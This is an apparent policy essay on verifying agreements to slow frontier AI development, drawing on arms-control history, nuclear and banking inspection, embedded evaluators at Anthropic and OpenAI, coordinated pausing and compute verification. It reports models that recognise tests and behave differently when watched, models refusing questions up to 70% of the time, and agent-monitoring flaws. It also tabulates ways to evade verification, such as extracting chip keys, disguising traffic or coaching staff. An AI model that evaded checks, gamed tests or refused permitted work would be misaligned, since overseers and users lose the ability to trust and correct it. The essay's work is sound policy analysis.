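The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

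The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. This was a real sacrifice, but it did not reassure Soviet officials, who could not verify the renunciation and expected a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed the announcement.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. Pharmaceutical laboratories can look much like weapons laboratories, so an inspector with enough access to tell them apart would also see much that the owner wanted to protect.

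### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating explains too little about why arms control is rare. A government can usually prove that it is not arming by giving inspectors enough access. If the inspectors would notice cheating at once, the other side doesn't need to trust the government. But governments often refuse to give that access, and fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why.

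In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state bound by an agreement can try to arm in secret at a cost of k. The attempt succeeds in a given period with probability λ and brings a gain of G, compared with being caught. If it does not succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. The most the state can lose when the deal ends is S, the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Leaving out the small discount for later payoffs, the state will comply if

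(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose G is 30, S is 5 and k is 0.5. If a secret attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors need about a 16% chance of detecting it. The required chance of detection rises to 44% if the attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and to 76% if it has a 15% chance. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring.

Inspectors checking whether a state is arming also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting problem the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement must allow enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the agreement. When no level of access meets both requirements, there is no deal. If inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, the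 two sides could always agree on enough monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so giving inspectors full access could have led to his death. American officials took his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

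Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction. Civilian factories could switch to making warplanes, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, Britain's promise to defend it against Germany would have lost much of its value.

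American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. By then satellites had improved, and each side could count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

These cases support the argument well, especially Iraq, where recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. But the theory assumes that both sides would gain from a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must first be open to a deal in principle, and that this openness was missing between the nuclear powers at the time of writing. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants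 to preserve.

Trachtenberg's objection, which is about rivalry more than distrust, would also rule out the INF Treaty, since Soviet and American aims still conflicted when the two countries signed it in 1987. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage, which could explain why such enemies can still agree. The INF Treaty could please Americans who wanted fewer missiles as well as those who liked that the Soviet Union had to destroy a thousand more than the United States.

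### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government regulation. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies supported INPO because they recognized that one company's actions affected all of them.

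Another presidential commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, studied INPO as a model for the oil industry. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, the commission explains that INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were volunteers from other companies who joined for that inspection alone. Each team spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and reviewing its findings.

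INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives privately and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain himself to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, who chaired one of the power companies, said that when INPO's CEO calls you, you call him back immediately (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

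INPO can put pressure on companies in ways other than embarrassment. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, in a part that INPO wrote, says INPO can take a problem to a company's board and finally suspend the company's membership. INPO also gives its evaluation reports to the industry's mutual insurer, which looks for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable. Devanney, a commentator who admires INPO, thinks a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. INPO otherwise keeps each plant's results confidential and expects members not to use what they learn for competitive advantage.

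American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Executives give INPO much of the credit, but the increase is only indirect evidence of better safety. Running time measures reliability more than safety, and companies had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. No American reactor has had another accident like Three Mile Island, but one came close to a serious failure. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had made a hole the size of a football in the reactor vessel's lid. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since 1979. The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone an inspection. According to Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), the agency rated Davis-Besse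 among the country's best plants on the same day that it reported how far the corrosion had reduced safety. INPO also supervised the plant, so both its inspectors and the NRC's had allowed the damage to grow for years.

### Examiners inside banks and a regulator that brokers pay for

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, where some of them work all year. Examiners can see loans, trading positions and internal risk reports. They also learn the secrets of competing banks, but the law strictly limits what they may disclose. Each bank can therefore give examiners information it would keep from competitors, which eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

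Supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash and its exposure to interest rates, but had not done enough to make the bank correct them quickly.

Brokerage firms pay for much of their own supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body formed in 2007, examines and fines firms and bars brokers from the industry. Most firms that deal with the public have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA's work. FINRA bars hundreds of people in a typical year, so industry funding evidently does not stop it from punishing brokers. But FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage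 without discovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. He ran it through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to examine. Inspectors who see only part of a company can approve that part in good faith and still miss a danger elsewhere.

The record is worse when supervision is voluntary. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". *Changing Business as Usual* compares this with the coal-ash industry, where a voluntary plan took the place of federal rules until a dam burst in Tennessee in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of waste.

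### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The INF Treaty worked partly because missiles are physical objects, so once a Soviet crew had blown up an SS-20, nobody could use it again. A developer that deletes an AI model in front of inspectors, however, may have kept a copy. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about cyber weapons, which they expect to be harder to limit than warships because they are not large and look too much like civilian software.

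AI chips and data centres, like warships, are physical objects, so an agreement would be easier to check if it limited large-scale computing. Inspectors would still have to know what the chips were doing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that states want to limit military technology without giving up its civilian uses, and a data centre can serve both. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of computing power were real and within the rules, and rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. Many of the tools for this do not exist yet.

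AI inspectors would have less time to catch cheating than naval spies did. A navy that secretly started a battleship would need years to finish it, whereas an AI company could overtake a rival within months. In the inequality above, a higher λ requires a higher τ, so AI inspectors would need to be better than naval spies were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an early lead in AI is worth less than the racers think. If they are right, inspectors could be less thorough.

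The trade-off between transparency and security may also be severe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer when civilian companies own the sites, because they hold fewer military secrets. This may not apply to AI, where a private company's training methods and model weights are what a rival government would want. The evidence that a company is obeying a limit is often on the same computers as the secrets that would help a competitor exceed it. METR faced this problem when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about its own acceleration. The INF sensor suggests a possible solution, since it checked one fact about each missile and revealed little else.

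An independent inspector could also help if both sides trusted it to keep their secrets. Banks accept such an arrangement because they all answer to the same government. The United States and China have no common government, and Beijing could cite Iraq as a reason to suspect that American spies would join an international inspection team.

INPO had the advantage of following a disaster that hurt every company in its industry. Power companies also had little to gain from another's accident, since most then had a monopoly in their own region. They could compare detailed data on their plants without starting a race, and INPO reports that they kept sharing data after some of them began to compete. AI companies, by contrast, can win customers from a rival in trouble, as Anthropic did during the Pentagon dispute, and sharing detailed data on their progress might intensify their race. The attack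 on Hugging Face alarmed the industry but did not threaten every company's right to operate. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 2001 as evidence that a shock can bring rivals together quickly. A worse AI incident might do the same for AI companies, but an incident serious enough to unite them could also do irreversible damage.

Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that an INPO for oil would raise antitrust concerns and expose proprietary information. Power companies largely avoided these problems, but AI developers, as competing private companies, face both. They also have no equivalent of the NRC, which can shut a reactor, and they can sell their models without a federal licence. Plans to copy INPO, FINRA or the arms-control inspectorates would therefore have to create both the inspections and the authority to back them up.

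Governments hold each other to agreements through the threat of reprisal. If Moscow had kept building SS-20s, Washington could have resumed building its own missiles. The same threat could enforce an agreement on AI if each side could detect a breach in time.

### The agreements that never happened

People remember the INF Treaty and INPO because they worked. Much less has been written about industries that never set up an inspectorate and arms races that no one tried to stop. A list of famous agreements can therefore show how rivals have cooperated, but it will exaggerate how often they do. Coe and Vaynman avoid part of this bias by also studying failures. The arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and even during the Cold War the two superpowers signed relatively few agreements.

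The successes are also a biased sample of technologies. Governments limited battleships and missile silos because they could already monitor them, and did not limit much of what they could not monitor. Coe and Vaynman suspect that arms-control agreements became more common in the late twentieth century because satellites and electronic surveillance let governments monitor more. If they are right, past agreements were rare partly because inspectors could see too little, and new ways of monitoring chips could make an agreement on AI more likely than the historical record suggests.

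## Inspectors, audits and shared rules among companies

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, but they have tried or proposed several ways to check one another, either directly or through a third party. The most important is the embedded evaluator, because most of the others depend on facts that only someone inside a company can confirm.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. On 15 October, Anthropic announced the access it had given the first of them. Six METR employees had company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The evaluators may not access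 customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in a few narrow categories that it set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says METR promised that its report would describe the limits of its work. METR's November report on Anthropic's acceleration disclosed the company's redactions.

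CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. In the lowest, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

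An evaluator with METR's access would have a good chance of catching a company that started a training run it had promised to delay. To hide the run, the company would have to keep it out of its engineers' conversations, its code and its computer records. Someone working in the building might also notice within days, which matters because only early detection deters cheating in a close race.

A small team of inspectors cannot read everything that a frontier developer produces. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Inspectors who depend on AI to read the evidence may overlook a violation even when the company hides nothing.

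### OpenAI's shorter assessments

OpenAI tried a small version of the same idea in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

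On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a larger programme. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
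| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

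Altman had promised access like an employee's, but the assessors have much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team also has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without having been approved by the company in advance, which would probably deter anyone who wanted to report a broken promise.

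OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mother Jones also reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams in many cases. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm the main restrictions.

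A competitor would care more about the scope of the assessments than about the missing Slack messages. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments will cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic could learn from the published reports that OpenAI's models behaved well in one training run, but not whether OpenAI had kept a promise to delay another. The assessments are also short. Apollo's will last four months and Transluce's six weeks, so a company that wanted to cheat could wait until the evaluators had left.

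Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also say that the programme retreats from Altman's promise and makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They had worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know the company well, though they have a grievance against it. OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information improperly while working with outside safety researchers. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who hear about it may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

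### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

Unlike banks, which do not choose their examiners, OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own evaluators. Even a nonprofit that funds its own work needs the company to invite it back, which gives it a reason not to be too harsh.

Money creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic says standards for funding are not settled, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

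The companies worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could carry secrets to competitors. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is useful because it can compare them by the same standard, but a leak from METR could damage both companies.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The clearest example of rivals checking each other directly is from June and July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its own filters that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

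*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and another Claude model scored them, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and often helped simulated users plan attacks or make drugs, usually after a simple request and sometimes after a flimsy excuse. All the models except o3 were prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users too readily.

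OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. On questions meant to catch models making up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time, so they made fewer false statements but were also less useful.

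Each company published results that favoured its competitor, which suggests the researchers were honest. Each also found problems the other could work on. But the exercise required little trust. Both companies had already released the models, so neither revealed a new product, and Bowman and colleagues could not run the tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. The results also came too late to affect a release, since OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when they appeared.

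### Frontier Model Forum, peer review and standards body

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when Felstead described it in 2025. The forum pays for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement among its members to share information. A member could learn about a new kind of attack before suffering it, but the forum cannot discover what a company decides to withhold. Felstead thinks the forum is well suited to general principles and joint policy statements, but that detailed technical work and binding commitments are easier to arrange directly between two companies.

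Musk's proposal of peer review would extend the 2025 exercise to unreleased models. Competitors would know where to look for flaws and have a strong incentive to find them, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate those flaws or copy what they saw. Each company could check the other's safety claims instead of taking them on trust, but would have to trust the other not to abuse its access. OpenAI and xAI, which have spent years suing each other, would struggle to agree on terms.

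Hassabis's industry-funded standards body would avoid this problem, since its own staff could test every company's models and competitors would see only the results. It could also collect the fees and assign the inspectors, so no company would choose its own. FINRA is funded by the brokerage industry and still punishes its members, but most brokerage firms have to join. If AI companies could leave the standards body whenever they disliked a result, it would have a strong incentive to keep its tests easy.

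OpenAI expects more capable models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, and expects today's alignment audits to become less reliable. A model might then pass even an honestly run test by behaving differently from how it would in use. Any scheme based on tests would therefore require companies to agree on new ones regularly, and each company might favour tests that its own models passed.

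### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a way for developers to slow down together in response to test results. Felstead summarises its five steps. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar model, and publishes no related research. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

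The third step is unusual. Under Anthropic's old policy, a company that found a danger in its own model had to stop while its competitors continued. Coordinated pausing would stop them all, so a company would no longer fall behind by reporting a failure. It might even gain if the pause delayed a competitor that had been ahead.

Disputes would still be likely. A competitor could deny that its model was similar to the one that failed, or claim that it already had adequate safeguards. Anthropic found that its own tests for biological weapons did not clearly show whether a model was dangerous. A company would be even less willing to accept an ambiguous result from another company's model. Developers could also avoid pauses by agreeing on tests that hardly any model would fail.

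Alaga and Schuett describe four ways companies could coordinate a pause. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, each sign a separate agreement with the same auditor, or obey a law requiring them to pause. A contract among the companies gives each one the clearest promise from the others, but it is also the option most likely to break competition law.

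### Measuring progress by perplexity

Another approach is to agree on a limit in advance and measure how close each company is to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes such a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

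log-perplexity = the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in the text.

Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, as is usual. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better, for example by developing a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written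 reasoning.

He lists four problems with his own measure. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after the first stage of training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor, tiny improvements could mean large gains in intelligence.

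For anyone who wants to slow AI down, the measure's most serious omission is later training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. The measure would have to be one of several, as Pachocki himself suggests.

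Comparing companies would also be difficult. Competitors cannot repeat OpenAI's test because it uses internal code that they cannot see. Inspectors could test every company's models on the same secret text if the companies let them, but differences in how the models divide text into tokens would still affect the scores. Microsoft's head of AI has said that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Google DeepMind researchers have also objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

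A limit on perplexity still has an advantage over the most familiar alternative, a limit on computing power. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, including the ones that improve pretraining, which a limit on perplexity would catch.

OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing the figures, which is some evidence that it takes the idea seriously. But it has not committed to anything, because Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Exact scores could intensify a close race, so it might be better for an inspector to report only whether each company was below the limit.

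### What antitrust law allows

Coordinated pausing and common limits would require competitors to agree to produce less, which American law normally treats as cartel behaviour. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

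Felstead thinks much safety work carries fairly little antitrust risk. Companies that test one another's models, exchange incident reports or jointly build a model for safety research would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. The risk grows when the exchange includes planned prices or release dates, or when a company can infer them from access to a competitor's unreleased model, as it might under Musk's peer review.

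Some well-meant agreements would be plainly illegal. Two companies could not agree to set a minimum price for their safest models, even to pay for safety research. They also could not agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers.

A pause is harder to classify, and its legality depends on how companies arrange it. A company that pauses on its own breaks no rule, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraining trade applies only to agreements. A pause required by law would also be legal. A contract between companies to pause could look like a textbook restriction of output. Separate agreements with a common auditor might have the same effect, since one company's failed test would stop the others, but the companies would have a better defence. They could cite a college football case in which the Supreme Court accepted that competing teams need some common rules to have a game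 at all.

Felstead applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's charter. OpenAI would be acting alone if it merely stopped competing with a safer project, but if it also assisted that project under an agreement, the two could face a claim that they had colluded to restrict output. Keeping the promise OpenAI made in 2018 to reassure people about a race might therefore have been risky.

Congress has protected cooperation among competitors before. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit their liability to actual damages rather than triple damages. The act would probably cover joint safety tests, and its protection of standards bodies could help Hassabis's plan. It excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to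 a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

Another precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. This exemption would remove the legal doubt about sharing incident reports, which companies already have the least reason to withhold. It would not protect an agreement to slow down unless a court interpreted "assistance" in preventing a risk broadly.

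Government guidance would be quicker than a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024, and they could issue new ones that cover AI safety. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan. But guidance would not stop private parties from bringing their own antitrust claims, as Musk's companies have already done against OpenAI.

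Doubt about what the law allows is a better excuse for the lack of a joint limit than for the gaps in the embedded evaluators' access. No antitrust rule that Felstead discusses would stop OpenAI from letting an independent assessor read its Slack messages.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

A law could require companies to slow down without needing them to agree with one another. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises five principles for such a law, which Amodei proposed in his November essay. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to build more capable ones, and meet safety thresholds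 before advancing.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, notes that regulators could extend the wait beyond the 60 to 90 days he suggests. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he would not let a company escape liability for harm just because it had followed the rules.

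Unlike a voluntary agreement among companies, such a law would bind Meta, whose chief executive sees less need for a slowdown, and would remove the antitrust problem. But companies could still follow its wording and ignore its purpose. thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic itself keeps one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. The government would also need inspectors who could tell real compliance from nominal compliance, so the fourth and fifth principles depend on the third.

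Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Their ban would need much the same inspections, as well as an agreed definition of "too powerful", which does not yet exist.

| Scheme | What a company could learn about a competitor | What it would still have to take on faith |
|---|---|---|
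| METR's access at Anthropic | Whether the competitor keeps its safety commitments | That METR is independent and misses little, and that the redactions hide nothing decisive |
| OpenAI's four assessments | How models behaved in the work that assessors examined | That OpenAI keeps its commitments, and behaves the same after they leave |
| Mutual tests of public models | How released models respond to the tester's scenarios | Everything about unreleased models |
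| Frontier Model Forum | Whatever the competitor chooses to share | That it shares its worst problems |
| Musk's peer review | Faults in a model before its release | That the reviewer will not copy the model, and that the company submitted the version it will sell |
| Hassabis's standards body | How every member's models did on the same tests | That the members who pay have not weakened the tests |
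| Coordinated pausing | That a model failed a test, and that others should stop | That nobody hides a failure or continues in secret |
| A limit on perplexity | How far pretraining has advanced, if inspectors measure it | That the score belongs to the competitor's best model, and that later training has not made it far more capable |
| Amodei's legislation | Whatever the inspectors report, including about unwilling companies | That the government will enforce the law fairly |

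Several entries in the last column disappear if the company also admits inspectors like METR's. A competitor could then rely on someone other than the developer to confirm that a perplexity score was genuine or that a pause had begun.

### Should companies police themselves?

The companies wrote most of these schemes and control most of those in operation. They decide which inspectors to admit, what to show them and when they must leave. A company that is free to end an inspection is most likely to do so when the inspectors are about to find a problem. Amodei agrees with critics that such schemes are not enough, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

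Existing law gives outsiders some power. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court could force OpenAI to produce records the company would never show a voluntary assessor. But the case concerns past events, and in a fast race a verdict years later would do little to reassure a competitor deciding whether to slow down now.

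Defenders of voluntary schemes can reply that the developers are moving faster than Congress. METR had desks at Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's promise, and OpenAI signed its agreements about nine weeks after Altman's. Congress had passed nothing by December. Democrats take control in January, but President Trump has opposed a slowdown and could veto a bill.

It makes sense to start with voluntary schemes because they are faster than legislation, but a law should follow. OpenAI's first assessments will probably be over before Congress could pass one, and legislators will write better rules if they can see which restrictions made the first inspections fail. A law could settle the terms that companies now negotiate with each evaluator, including how long inspectors stay and whether employees may speak to them in private. However, a company may offer a modest pilot to make a law seem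 unnecessary. OpenAI's decision to present its assessments as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, is a reason to watch for this.

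## Technical means of verifying an agreement between states

An American law could put inspectors inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but not inside a Chinese data centre. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would need checks that work even if one of them wants to cheat and controls the chips, buildings and staff being inspected. Most proposals rely on monitoring compute, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.

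The evidence on such checks comes mainly from design studies and expert judgement rather than field trials. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that the vast majority of their approaches need years of research before they can be used. Experiments so far have mostly used individual chips or simulations.

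### Checking a ceiling on training

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban anyone on their territory from training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). A US executive order temporarily required developers to report training runs above that size. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit in 29 days.

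Inspectors would have four tasks, according to Baker and colleagues. They would confirm that the declared work was real and that it obeyed the rule, and they would rule out undeclared work on both known and hidden chips. A government that plans to cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false report 95% of the time but find a hidden cluster of chips only 20% of the time, the government will build a hidden cluster.

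Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, each could do all four tasks without the others.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | Extract a chip's secret key, or exploit a flaw in its design | Commercial versions exist, but a capable state could probably break them |
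| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't match the declared work | Disguise the traffic, or use a cable without a tap | Designs only; the strongest kind needs new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Make hidden work resemble permitted work | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that employees know about | Involve few people and choose loyal ones | Could begin soon |
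| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Coach employees to lie | Could begin soon |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden clusters | Isolate and watch everyone involved | In use for other purposes; success rate unknown |

Several weak verification layers can add up to a strong check. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of exposing a breach, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would expose it. But the layers may not be independent, because a security service that can silence whistleblowers can also prepare employees for interviews.

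### Declaring and tracking chips

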